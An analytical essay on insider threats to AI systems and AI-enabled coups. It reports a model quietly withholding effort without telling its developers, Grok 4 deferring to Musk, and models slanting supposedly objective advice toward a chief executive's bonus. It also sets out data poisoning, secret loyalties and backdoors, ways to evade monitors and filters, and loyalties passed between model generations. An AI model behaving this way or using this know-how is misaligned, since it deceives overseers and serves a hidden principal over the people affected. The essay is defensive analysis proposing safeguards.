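Arms manufacturers already make weapons that could overthrow governments, but Davidson told interviewer Daniel Filan that he knew of no manufacturer that had tried this. He explained that their weapons needed soldiers, who were loyal to the law, and that several manufacturers would have had to collude. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and perhaps only one to three companies will have the most powerful systems. *AI-enabled coups* adds that a lead of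 a few months could become enormous once AI accelerates research.

For now, rival developers look like a check on any one company. Axios reported that when Anthropic disclosed Model 2, OpenAI also had a strong unreleased model, Astra, and was slowing its release because OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Rivals are less of a check on a head of state, because even a competitor with equally good AI cannot install it on the army's robots.

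Whistleblowers are another obstacle. Davidson agrees that somebody would talk if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup. Employees of AI companies do talk. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that more than two dozen people spoke to Axios in late 2026 about unreleased models, and that some feared executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. They were worried about control of the models and had not uncovered a plot. But in 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reported that many worried employees expected to lose their influence over decisions if they went public.

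*AI-enabled coups* replies that a leader who gives orders only to AI need not reveal the plan to any employee. This seems right about a fully automated company, but the leading companies still employ thousands of people. The objection therefore has considerable force today, though it weakens as AI replaces more teams.

Staff trying to seize power would also need physical force, for example to arrest a legislature, and a model's advice can't provide that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a government may supply the force by automating its army, which someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could then seize. A group with exclusive access to the models might also design weapons and build them in automated factories, without the many workers who would normally give the project away. The force could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup. Davidson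 suggests that 10% of a robot army might be enough if the other 90% were built to stay passive in a constitutional crisis.

Their answer is more convincing about presidents than about company executives. A president may get an obedient army through open political pressure, but an executive has to take control of someone else's army, which Davidson admits could turn out to be impossible. Real militaries would use hundreds of specialised AI systems and inspect them for this kind of interference. Davidson is also much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI already in the army, because the plot would then rely on what he calls the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

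A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that having influence is far from seizing power. Company leaders already use AI to increase their influence. Davidson gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says has changed the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk likes. Most people who would do that would presumably never attempt a coup, and Davidson acknowledges that many executives may be unwilling to take that decisive step. He and his co-authors also acknowledge that nobody knows how much better than humans AI will become at political strategy.

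They reply that some leaders may be opportunists, who plan to seize power only once they find that they easily could, and that there may be no single decisive act. An elected leader can weaken the courts and legislature a little at a time, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. AI could help at each stage, with legal analysis, propaganda or surveillance, and no stage would have to look like a coup. The gap is still an important reason to keep the probability of a leader seizing power well below that of the leader merely gaining influence.

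### When a well-aligned model makes things worse

The better an unrestricted model follows instructions, the more useful it is to a hostile insider. Researchers often describe alignment as getting an AI to do what a person wants, and Filan observed on AXRP that the simplest coup by a head of state relies on that technology. Staging a coup with an unreliable robot army would be risky, so a president who knew the army was misaligned would be unwise to try. That deterrent disappears if engineers make the army reliable and everyone knows it.

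Davidson replied that the president may go ahead with the coup even if the AI only seems aligned, and that the AI may later remove the president. He argued that alignment research affects who ends up in charge after the coup more than whether the coup happens, unless people would otherwise have known that the AI was untrustworthy.

AI control does little to prevent staff from misusing unrestricted internal models, because it is designed to detect models that act against their operators' wishes, and a model that obeys an insider is doing what its operator wants. To catch this misuse, a monitor would have to judge the insider's instructions as well as the model's behavior.

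The alternative is a model that declines some orders no matter who gives them, but such refusals also get in the way of honest work. Anthropic once asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, for a controlled safety experiment. Claude was willing to improve existing methods, but it held back on inventing new ones and did not plainly say so, and staff discovered this only three days later, as thezvi recounts. Anthropic was reasonably troubled by this, since researchers need to know when a model is not doing what they asked. But an insider who wanted to corrupt a future model might make the same request. If Anthropic trained Claude to comply fully with the safety team, it would need another way to stop Claude from complying with the insider.

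## Insiders who tamper with training or with monitors

Besides asking an unrestricted model for help, which leaves the model unchanged, insiders could alter the model itself or the programs that monitor it. Their colleagues would keep relying on both. The insider would need permission to change some part of the training pipeline or the systems around it, and the chance that anyone notices depends heavily on which part.

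### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes the model worse (for example, less intelligent or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by questioning the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find. In one of their examples, a military drone works properly until it detects a particular marking, then fails to engage the target. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, where the model works out for itself how to help its principal.

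They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because a damaged model scores worse on standard tests. That is plausible for a finished model, but sabotage during training can look like ordinary bad luck, as seems to have happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

In October 2024, after rumours on social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had sacked an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. It denied that the damage exceeded $10 million and said its commercial services were unaffected, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for so much money. An internal notice accused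 Tian of altering code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to an unnamed insider cited in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

Two years later, Tian gave his own version on a podcast, and former colleagues circulated a long document disputing it. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the two accounts. Tian now admits that he interfered with another intern's programs, but says he did it about five times in roughly ten days, and only because that intern had been stopping other people's work. The former colleagues describe four months of disruption to two projects, including a strategically important video-generation model. ByteDance's own notice gave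 a period of intermediate length, June and July 2024, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*.

By the colleagues' account, the team spent much of that time hunting for a fault. Errors came and went, so when a run recovered after a fix, nobody could tell whether the fix had worked. The cause might have been the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and each possibility took another round of experiments to rule out. They say Tian attended some of the meetings about the problem. On 30 July someone investigating a failed job happened to notice altered code on one machine. That gave the team a reason to check the login records, which showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's personal directory.

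A first-instance court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. Three former colleagues signed the document, which makes it somewhat more credible, but neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to its new allegations when 凤凰网 published its report.

Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on training infrastructure quite plausible but leave them out of their analysis. If the colleagues are right, ByteDance suffered such an attack in 2024, and standard tests of a finished model would have been little use against it.

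### Where an insider could make a change

The table follows a model from its first data to the monitor that watches it in use.

| Part | Access a change needs | Possible harm | Record it leaves | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | None for public sources; otherwise the data team's access | A weaker model or a backdoor | Source addresses, collection times, earlier copies | Filters and provenance records |
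| Post-training data | Usually internal access to private datasets | A backdoor, perhaps a secret loyalty | Dataset versions and approvals | Filters, provenance records, repeated training |
| Data filters | Permission to change the filter or the data that trained it | Poisoned data enters later models | Code history | Planted test samples |
| Stored weights | Permission to write to model storage or servers | A different model replaces the approved one | Storage and access logs | A signed fingerprint |
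| System prompt | Permission to edit a text file | Slanted answers for every user at once | Edit history | A fingerprint of the text, or publication |
| Monitor | Permission to change its training, instructions or settings | Harmful actions pass without a flag | Version history | Planted bad actions, or a second monitor from elsewhere |

Most of these records exist only if the company chose to keep them, and an insider with enough permissions may be able to edit them.

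### Training data

Pre-training data is the only part of the pipeline that an attacker can reach from outside the company, because much of it comes from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. An outsider who tries this cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" and are unsure whether it is too indirect to produce a sophisticated secret loyalty. Later training might also gradually remove the planted behaviour.

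In their view, post-training is more exposed to insiders for three reasons. The data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to alter it. An insider can also study the company's filters and prepare data that gets past them. And companies probably vet post-training data less carefully, because they know that strangers try to poison internet data but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. The last reason is a plausible guess about company practice. The first has exceptions, because some companies train on users' ratings of answers, which outsiders can influence.

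Companies use filters, programs that look for harmful material and remove it, on both kinds of data. Banerjee and Aarne use an Anthropic experiment to show how accurate a filter has to be. The experiment found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. At an average of 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, those documents contain about 287,500 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to submit a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. That is still only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

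The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, and that the filter never discards harmless text. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the data would discard a trillion harmless tokens, so a company can't simply make the filter stricter.

Poisoned data should be easier to find when it makes up more of the dataset, because even a small random sample is then likely to include some. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned, along with monitoring of the dataset at the same levels. Even the lowest of these proportions is about 10,000 times the one in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. Such high proportions are more realistic in post-training, where datasets are much smaller than in pre-training. Filters will probably catch a careless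 insider, but they may miss a skilled one even when the proportion is high. Banerjee and Aarne cite recent research in which poisoned data got past even a checker that knew what the attack was.

Provenance records can help even when nobody recognises bad content. For each item from the web, the company stores its address and when it was collected. For synthetic data, which AI models generate, it stores which model produced each sample, because a compromised model could pass its disposition on to the models that learn from it. A log also lists every later filter and alteration. If the finished model behaves strangely, investigators can trace which data it learned from, who added that data and what else came from the same source.

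These records can be trusted only if they are protected from tampering. Write-once storage lets users add files but not change or delete existing ones. An insider could still add a bad file, but could not later remove it or replace it with a clean one. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate locations and periodically comparing them.

A recent criminal case in Beijing shows how much an insider can delete from ordinary storage. According to *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline, an engineer logged into a group of servers in September 2024 with an old password that still worked, although his department had told staff it was giving up access. He started deleting another department's files and left for the day. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training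 material and models it had developed. The engineer said he had thought the files were useless, but prosecutors concluded that he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's computers. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

He apparently wanted the space, not to harm any model, so this is a borderline case of sabotage. Withdrawing his access would have prevented it, and write-once storage or a separate copy would have limited the loss.

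Keeping complete records is expensive, and a company can't create them after a problem appears. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the possibility that defenders can win only if they record all training data. If so, companies may need to start building recording systems well before the danger is pressing.

### The filters themselves

An insider can also weaken the filter that screens training data, rather than tamper with the data itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe replacing a good filter with a less accurate one, or interfering while colleagues are developing it. Interfering with development is a kind of indirect poisoning, since many filters are themselves trained models. Weakening a filter does little harm in itself, but it lets in poisoned data that somebody else may have supplied, and one change can affect every model trained afterwards.

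One proposed check is to plant samples that a working filter should catch. Suppose a company mixes 200 known bad samples into the incoming data, and its filter normally catches 95% of such samples. The filter should miss about 10, and chance alone would seldom push that much above 16, so 40 misses would mean that something has changed.

This test is good at detecting a general loss of accuracy. But an insider might weaken the filter against only one kind of data, and if no planted sample is of that kind, the number of misses will stay at about 10. An insider who knows which samples are planted can also make sure the filter still catches them. The test is therefore much more useful if a separate team chooses the samples, keeps them secret and replaces them often.

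Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar separation for the filters, with different teams building different stages so that no single engineer understands the whole. They concede that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. The separation also concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system, any of whom might be the insider.

### Stored weights

Crude damage to a model's weights is easy to spot because developers save copies throughout training and record the model's error rate at each point, so a sudden jump stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the approved one with it. The substitute could be as capable as the original, so performance tests might not reveal the swap.

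A signed hash of a model's weights can reveal whether someone has swapped the model. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. When the company approves a model, a program hashes the whole file of weights, and an authorised person signs the string with a secret digital key so that others can confirm who approved it. Later, a program hashes the weights on the servers and compares the result with the signed string.

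An attacker who controls a server might make it report the expected string no matter what it is running, so Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have the server report through a channel enforced by hardware.

A fingerprint shows only that two files are identical. If an insider corrupts the model before the company signs it, the model will pass every later fingerprint check. The signature also offers little protection if the insider holds the key. Within these limits, comparing fingerprints is probably the most dependable check in the pipeline, and it requires few resources. The former colleagues at ByteDance also allege that a model Tian gave the team to try out was a publicly available one, not the one his project had trained. That remains an allegation, but comparing the fingerprint of the model on the server with that of the project's saved weights would have immediately shown whether it was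 true.

A fingerprint, or hash, of the weights is of little use during training, because training changes the weights. A large run may adjust every weight many thousands of times, and each adjustment legitimately changes the hash, so there is no approved version to compare it with. The company can sign the copies it saves along the way, which protects them in storage, but it can't tell from the signatures whether someone tampered with the training between one copy and the next.

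One solution would be to record the weights before and after every training step, along with the batch of data, the settings and the random numbers used. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take about 200,000 terabytes, and the data, settings and random numbers would add to that.

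The alternative is to make training repeatable. The company saves the weights only occasionally, but logs the data, the settings and the random numbers for every step. An auditor picks two saved copies, reruns the logged steps from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. The two won't match if somebody added unrecorded data or altered the weights in between.

At present, an honest run might also fail to match. Thousands of chips share the work, and they do not always add up their results in the same order. Because computers round numbers as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total, and later steps can magnify the difference. The hashes then differ. Auditors could accept results that are close enough, but an insider might be able to hide a small change within the tolerance. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on training that gives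 exactly the same result every time.

Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so auditors would probably check a sample. If they repeat a random 5% of the stretches and an insider tampered with only one, they have a 5% chance of picking it. If the insider tampered with 20, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeated training is better at catching a long campaign than a single change. It also detects only departures from the log, so if an insider added poisoned data through the normal process, the results would match perfectly. Someone still has to examine the logged data.

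### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a model's operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it requires no training and no access to the weights, takes minutes, and can affect every user at once. Because the edit leaves the weights unchanged, a fingerprint of them would still match. Banerjee and Aarne add that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted earlier, so two changes that look harmless separately might do damage together.

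xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt for two incidents involving its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users who got Grok to reveal its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on the social network X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anybody, thinking it would help. The company removed it.

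On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The next day, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for such incidents around the clock.

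Both changes came to light because users noticed them. In February users could read the offending line, and in May the answers were so odd that the change was hard to miss. A subtler edit to a secret prompt might have lasted much longer.

The dispute is over who was responsible, and the public evidence does not settle it. xAI did not name the person behind the May change or publish logs that would let outsiders check its explanation. Musk himself had made similar claims about South Africa, and critics doubted that an employee had acted alone. An edit history that outsiders could trust would at least show whose account made the change, though not whether somebody more senior had asked for it.

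Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, lets any interested user audit it. Users also need to know that the published prompt is the one in use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend attestation, which gives users technical proof of which model and system prompt are producing the answers.

### Monitors and who supplies them

An insider can tamper with an AI monitor in most of the ways they could tamper with other AI models, because it too has training data, weights and instructions. Research has shown that someone with access to a monitor's training can compromise the monitor without weakening it enough for routine testing to detect. It is less clear how well such changes would survive a company's full development process. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether backdoors survive the training used to build safety classifiers.

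A compromised monitor does no visible harm and may still flag almost everything it flagged before. If a company's monitors flag 100,000 records a week and an insider makes them ignore one rare kind of action, the total might fall by ten, which nobody would notice. Planting bad actions to see whether the monitors flag them is a better test, but like planting samples to test a filter, it reveals only the blind spots that somebody thought to test.

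A monitor from the same company as the model may also share its training data, infrastructure and staff, so one insider might be able to corrupt both. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, whose paper on secret loyalties the research agenda summarises, suggest that defenders may need monitors from an independent source. They advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to obtain evaluation tools separately from the systems they evaluate. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that a government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have its employees use each model to check the others' work.

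Suppose there is a 2% chance that an insider has corrupted the model and a 2% chance that one has corrupted the monitor. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If the same insider would always corrupt both, it is 1 in 50. The two are rarely fully independent, even when they come from different developers, because both developers may collect the same poisoned web pages or a state may have recruited somebody at each. If there is an additional 0.5% chance of a shared cause, the chance that both are corrupt rises to about 1 in 185. That is still much better than 1 in 50, but most of the remaining risk comes from what the two have in common, and adding another monitor with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

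Outside monitors also have drawbacks. To check a coding agent's work, the supplier's model has to read the developer's most valuable code, and the supplier may be a competitor with insiders of its own. The developer can reduce that risk by running the monitor on its own servers, but then its own staff could alter the monitor. The supplier could detect such changes by signing fingerprints of the monitor's weights and instructions and verifying them remotely. The outside monitor would also have to watch the developer's latest unreleased model, which may be more capable than the monitor.

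Even when an outside supplier builds the monitor, the developer's engineers normally still set the threshold and decide which records the monitor receives. An insider who controls those settings could evade an uncompromised monitor by sending it only harmless records. Preventing this would require the supplier to receive records directly from the systems that produce them and to report to someone other than the people who run those systems. This could restrain an engineer, but an executive might still be able to cancel the supplier's contract.

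## Models trained to serve a hidden principal

An insider who tampers with a model usually wants one particular result, such as a missed flag or a slanted answer. An attacker who instills a secret loyalty trains the model to serve someone's interests more generally, and may let the model decide how to do so.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty meets three conditions. Somebody instilled it on purpose, it favours an identifiable principal, and nobody has disclosed it to the people who operate, audit and use the model.

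The principal is usually a person, a company or a state, but it can also be an office. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of the President of the United States. Loyalty to that office would presumably pass to whoever won the next election. The essay also distinguishes being loyal to a principal from sharing the principal's values. Suppose the principal cares about animal welfare. A model that values animal welfare for its own sake will often do what the principal wants, but if the principal loses interest in animals, it will keep promoting their welfare, whereas a loyal model will stop.

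Several other things can look like a secret loyalty, and each fails at least one condition.

| Case | Example | Intended? | Identifiable principal? | Undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | An employee alters training data so that the model favours that employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open loyalty | A buyer's AI agent bargains for the buyer, as everyone knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidental misalignment | A model develops a drive for self-preservation during training | No | No | Yes |
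| Political bias | A model gives answers slanted towards the Chinese Communist Party on every topic | Sometimes | Not necessarily | Often, but it shows |
| Ordinary backdoor | A coding model adds a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

An open loyalty can be proper. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes AI agents trained to complete a task for the party they represent while withholding information that the other side could exploit. A human broker does the same. The agent would have a secret loyalty only if, say, a company sold it to both sides as a neutral mediator. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, since outsiders can see them. They want technical work on secret loyalties because they are designed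 to escape that scrutiny.

Political bias is harder to distinguish from secret loyalty, because a bias that a state planted in its own favour would meet all three conditions, at least until somebody noticed it. The difference is then one of degree. A biased model slants its opinions everywhere, while a secretly loyal model might write honest essays about Chinese politics and still sabotage one piece of military software.

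There is also no sharp line between secret loyalties and backdoors, because a backdoor can serve a principal. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the harmful act in advance, while a model with a fully developed loyalty chooses it at the time. A password that only switches off a model's refusals is a backdoor but not a loyalty, because it works for anyone who learns it.

Writers disagree about whether the definition of a secret loyalty should include intent. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* separates the origin of a motive from whom it favours, so it allows for accidental secret loyalties, for example when a badly designed reward teaches a model to favour the chief executive. It seems better to keep intent in the definition, because only an intended loyalty involves a person who knows about it, plans to use it and might be deterred. The model's behaviour could still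 look the same to a user in both cases.

### How widely a loyalty acts, and how freely

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions rather than carrying out one the attacker specified. Both are matters of degree, but combining their extremes gives four cases.

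| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts only on a narrow trigger** | A password makes a coding model insert one particular flaw | A codeword tells the model that its principal needs help, and the model decides what would help |
| **Acts in many circumstances** | Whenever an election comes up, the model repeats the same claim in favour of one candidate | The model examines every task for a chance to help its principal |

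Hidden loyalties can range from a fixed-trigger backdoor to a model that continually looks for ways to help its principal. The second requires far more of the model, which has to know who the principal is and what they want, notice an opportunity, judge the risk of getting caught, and pick an action that suits the situation.

Giving a model the knowledge it needs is probably easier than giving it a lasting disposition to act on that knowledge, at least when the principal is famous. A large model's training data already includes a great deal about the Chinese government's aims, for example, and about how spies and propagandists behave. Training the disposition could go wrong. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants Claude to lean towards Kim Jong Un's position whenever Korea or sanctions come up, and to behave normally otherwise. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments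 in general, which people would soon notice. He adds that there is little evidence so far that this kind of failure will stop attackers.

Even a model correctly trained to be loyal to a hidden principal must decide whether to follow the principal's instructions or their deeper values, and what to do if those values conflict or the principal changes their mind. If it needs the principal to settle these questions, it must receive messages from them and verify that they don't come from an impostor. The conspiracy then has a communication channel that someone could discover.

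*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also points out that loyalty to a living person rules out some of the worst outcomes. A model whose only goal was to make paperclips might be willing to kill everyone. A model that serves a chief executive has to keep the executive alive and protect the family, associates and legacy the executive cares about, and it should avoid anything the executive would condemn. This somewhat eases the concern about extinction but does very little to ease the concern about tyranny.

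An attacker who gives the model more freedom therefore has to trust it with decisions nobody has tested, whereas a fixed action is easy to test in advance. If the training failed without the attacker noticing, the attacker might give power to a model that was only pretending to be loyal, and both attacker and defender would lose.

### What researchers have built

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Fabien Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They started from three versions of Qwen-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The principal was a politician they do not name. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would have helped that politician, the model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, it was meant to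 behave like an ordinary assistant.

In 200 test conversations that met the condition, each of the three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. In 200 that did not meet it, the worst model did so five times, and in 100 conversations about other politicians, none did so more than once. The largest model did no better than the smallest, so size does not seem to have been the obstacle for a loyalty this narrow. A fourth model with simpler training also encouraged extremists who favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, and most of those politicians resembled the intended one. This is the kind of spillover in Banerjee's Korean example, though the three better-trained models largely avoided it.

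For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained an ordinary backdoor that made the model declare its love for the politician when the user typed a set phrase about being fed up with a sunset. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the greater complexity of the loyal behaviour. Some of the gap may instead arise because encouraging violence goes against the model's earlier safety training, while declaring love for a politician is harmless. This single comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

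The loyalty was also unreliable. In conversations with an automated auditor that already knew both the politician and the condition, each of the three models showed it in 40 to 50% of 20 attempts. Even these rates overstate the effect of the training, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before it was trained to be loyal. Models trained on more diluted data showed the behaviour in no more than 3 of 100 audits. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, which is plausible but untested.

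These models are close to backdoors on both dimensions. They act in one kind of conversation and always do the same sort of thing, though they choose the wording. None looked for other ways to advance the politician's career.

Newer work is slightly more varied. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* (xero91) describes ten small loyal models that a participant produced at an Apart Research hackathon on secret loyalties. Their principals fall into five categories, but each loyalty is again narrow and activates only on a trigger. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* (Shamsi) goes further, with models that have "broad" activation and actions that vary with the situation. One set covertly favours Coca-Cola or Pepsi over its rival. Another model champions *Shrek* as the best film ever made when asked about films, and otherwise behaves normally.

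Here, a "broad" loyalty is one that needs no password, but it still covers only one subject. Favouring a soft drink requires no planning, patience or estimate of who is watching. None of these experiments shows a model strategically pursuing a principal's interests across different kinds of work. Lamerton and Kwon are still recruiting researchers to find out how broad a loyalty can be, in both its triggers and its subject matter, according to *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from MATS, the research training programme where they are mentors. Nobody has published a case of a loyalty deliberately planted in a commercial model, though a successful one would by definition be hard to find.

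### Grok 4 and deference that nobody admits to planning

The closest thing to a real case concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's statements before answering. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the behaviour and thought there was "a good chance" that xAI had not intended it. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

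xAI gave its explanation in a public statement, which Fortune (2025) quotes. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. The same statement described a second fault. Asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral joke in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In both cases, the model was apparently going online to find out who it was.

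This account is believable, especially because xAI had no reason to want the answer that the second fault produced. However, it comes from the company with the most to lose from a different explanation, and outsiders could not inspect the training that produced the behaviour. xAI changed the system prompt to say that following the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and it promised a fix to the underlying model. This remedy doesn't settle the matter, because a new prompt can suppress a behaviour without removing it from the weights.

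Grok 4 clearly meets one of the three conditions, since Musk is an identifiable principal. The deference was undisclosed in that xAI had not announced it, but the model did little to hide its searches. Intent has not been established. The case is best described as undisclosed deference of unknown origin to a particular person.

A recent experiment makes the accidental explanation more plausible. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from eight developers to advise an invented company on whether to cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to miss that target by $30,000, and cutting research or marketing would close the gap but reduce future profits. Depending on the prompt, the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every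 prompt asked for objective advice, and none asked the model to protect the bonus.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor and 3.5% for those reporting to the board. In a further test that varied who would get the bonus, the shortfall raised the cuts by 12.2% of the budget if the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4.2% if it belonged to another executive. The shortfall made no detectable difference when the investment could not affect the target.

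The effect is modest. The comparison with the auditor alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus under the chief executive, and most of the eight were small or old by late 2026. The models also defer to whoever the prompt names as the boss, so a new chief executive would receive the same deference from the day of the appointment. Still, the effect shows that a model can favour a powerful person, and present the result as neutral advice, without anyone having planned it.

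Accidental deference is less dangerous than a planted loyalty, because the person it favours has not planned to use it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a chief executive who discovered such deference would be more likely to report it than to stage a coup, though its author guesses that at least two current chief executives would side with the model. The more lasting problem may be that, if models often drift towards their owners' views, an owner who planted a loyalty can claim that it was also an accident.

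### Why an attacker might wait

Banerjee sets three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they intend, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to make a difference. He thinks AI developers have met, or nearly met, the first condition, and he is least sure about the second. He names three abilities that might each be enough for the third: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He expects automated AI research to arrive soonest.

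An attacker who moves before then risks discovery for little reward. The attacker may also have to start again with each new model, since a loyalty in one model does not automatically carry over to the next. If each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of planting a loyalty in five successive models without getting caught is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the first model could plant the loyalty in the other four, the attacker would have to act only once.

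That advantage is smaller than it looks. If the model's four attempts were each as risky as the attacker's own, the chance that all five went undiscovered would still be 59%. The attacker gains only if the model is better at the job than a person, fewer people are watching, or investigators who discover an attempt trace it no further than the model. All of these become more likely as models improve and take over more of the work, so an attacker has a reason to wait for a model that can plant loyalties easily rather than use one that barely can.

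An attacker also has good reasons not to wait. Security may be weakest today, and companies might later start recording all their training data. A spy agency can also benefit from much less than a coup. Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then banks, military contractors and government agencies have installed the flawed code. The corrupted model needs no strategy of its own and no successors. So the argument for waiting, though strong for an attacker who wants to seize power, is weak for one who wants to steal secrets or break things.

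If an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run, the honest training in the last three months might gradually remove it. Banerjee thinks the loyalty can survive only if the model resists change, so the attacker could try to make the model resist it. The attacker could instead plant the loyalty at the very end of the run, but companies keep updating their models after release, so there may be no final stage of training.

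### Passing the loyalty on

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how one loyal model could lead to many. A chief executive who has replaced the staff with obedient AI orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. After that, each generation designs the next to be loyal too, without any human having to know or do anything. Eventually the company supplies the army with AI systems that are loyal to the same person.

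Each handover has several steps. The loyal model needs a job that affects its successor, such as writing training examples or grading answers, and has to use it to shape the successor's motives, not merely its style. The change then has to survive the rest of training and get past the company's checks, and the company has to choose that successor for important work. A company that trains several candidates and discards most of them might discard the loyal one by chance.

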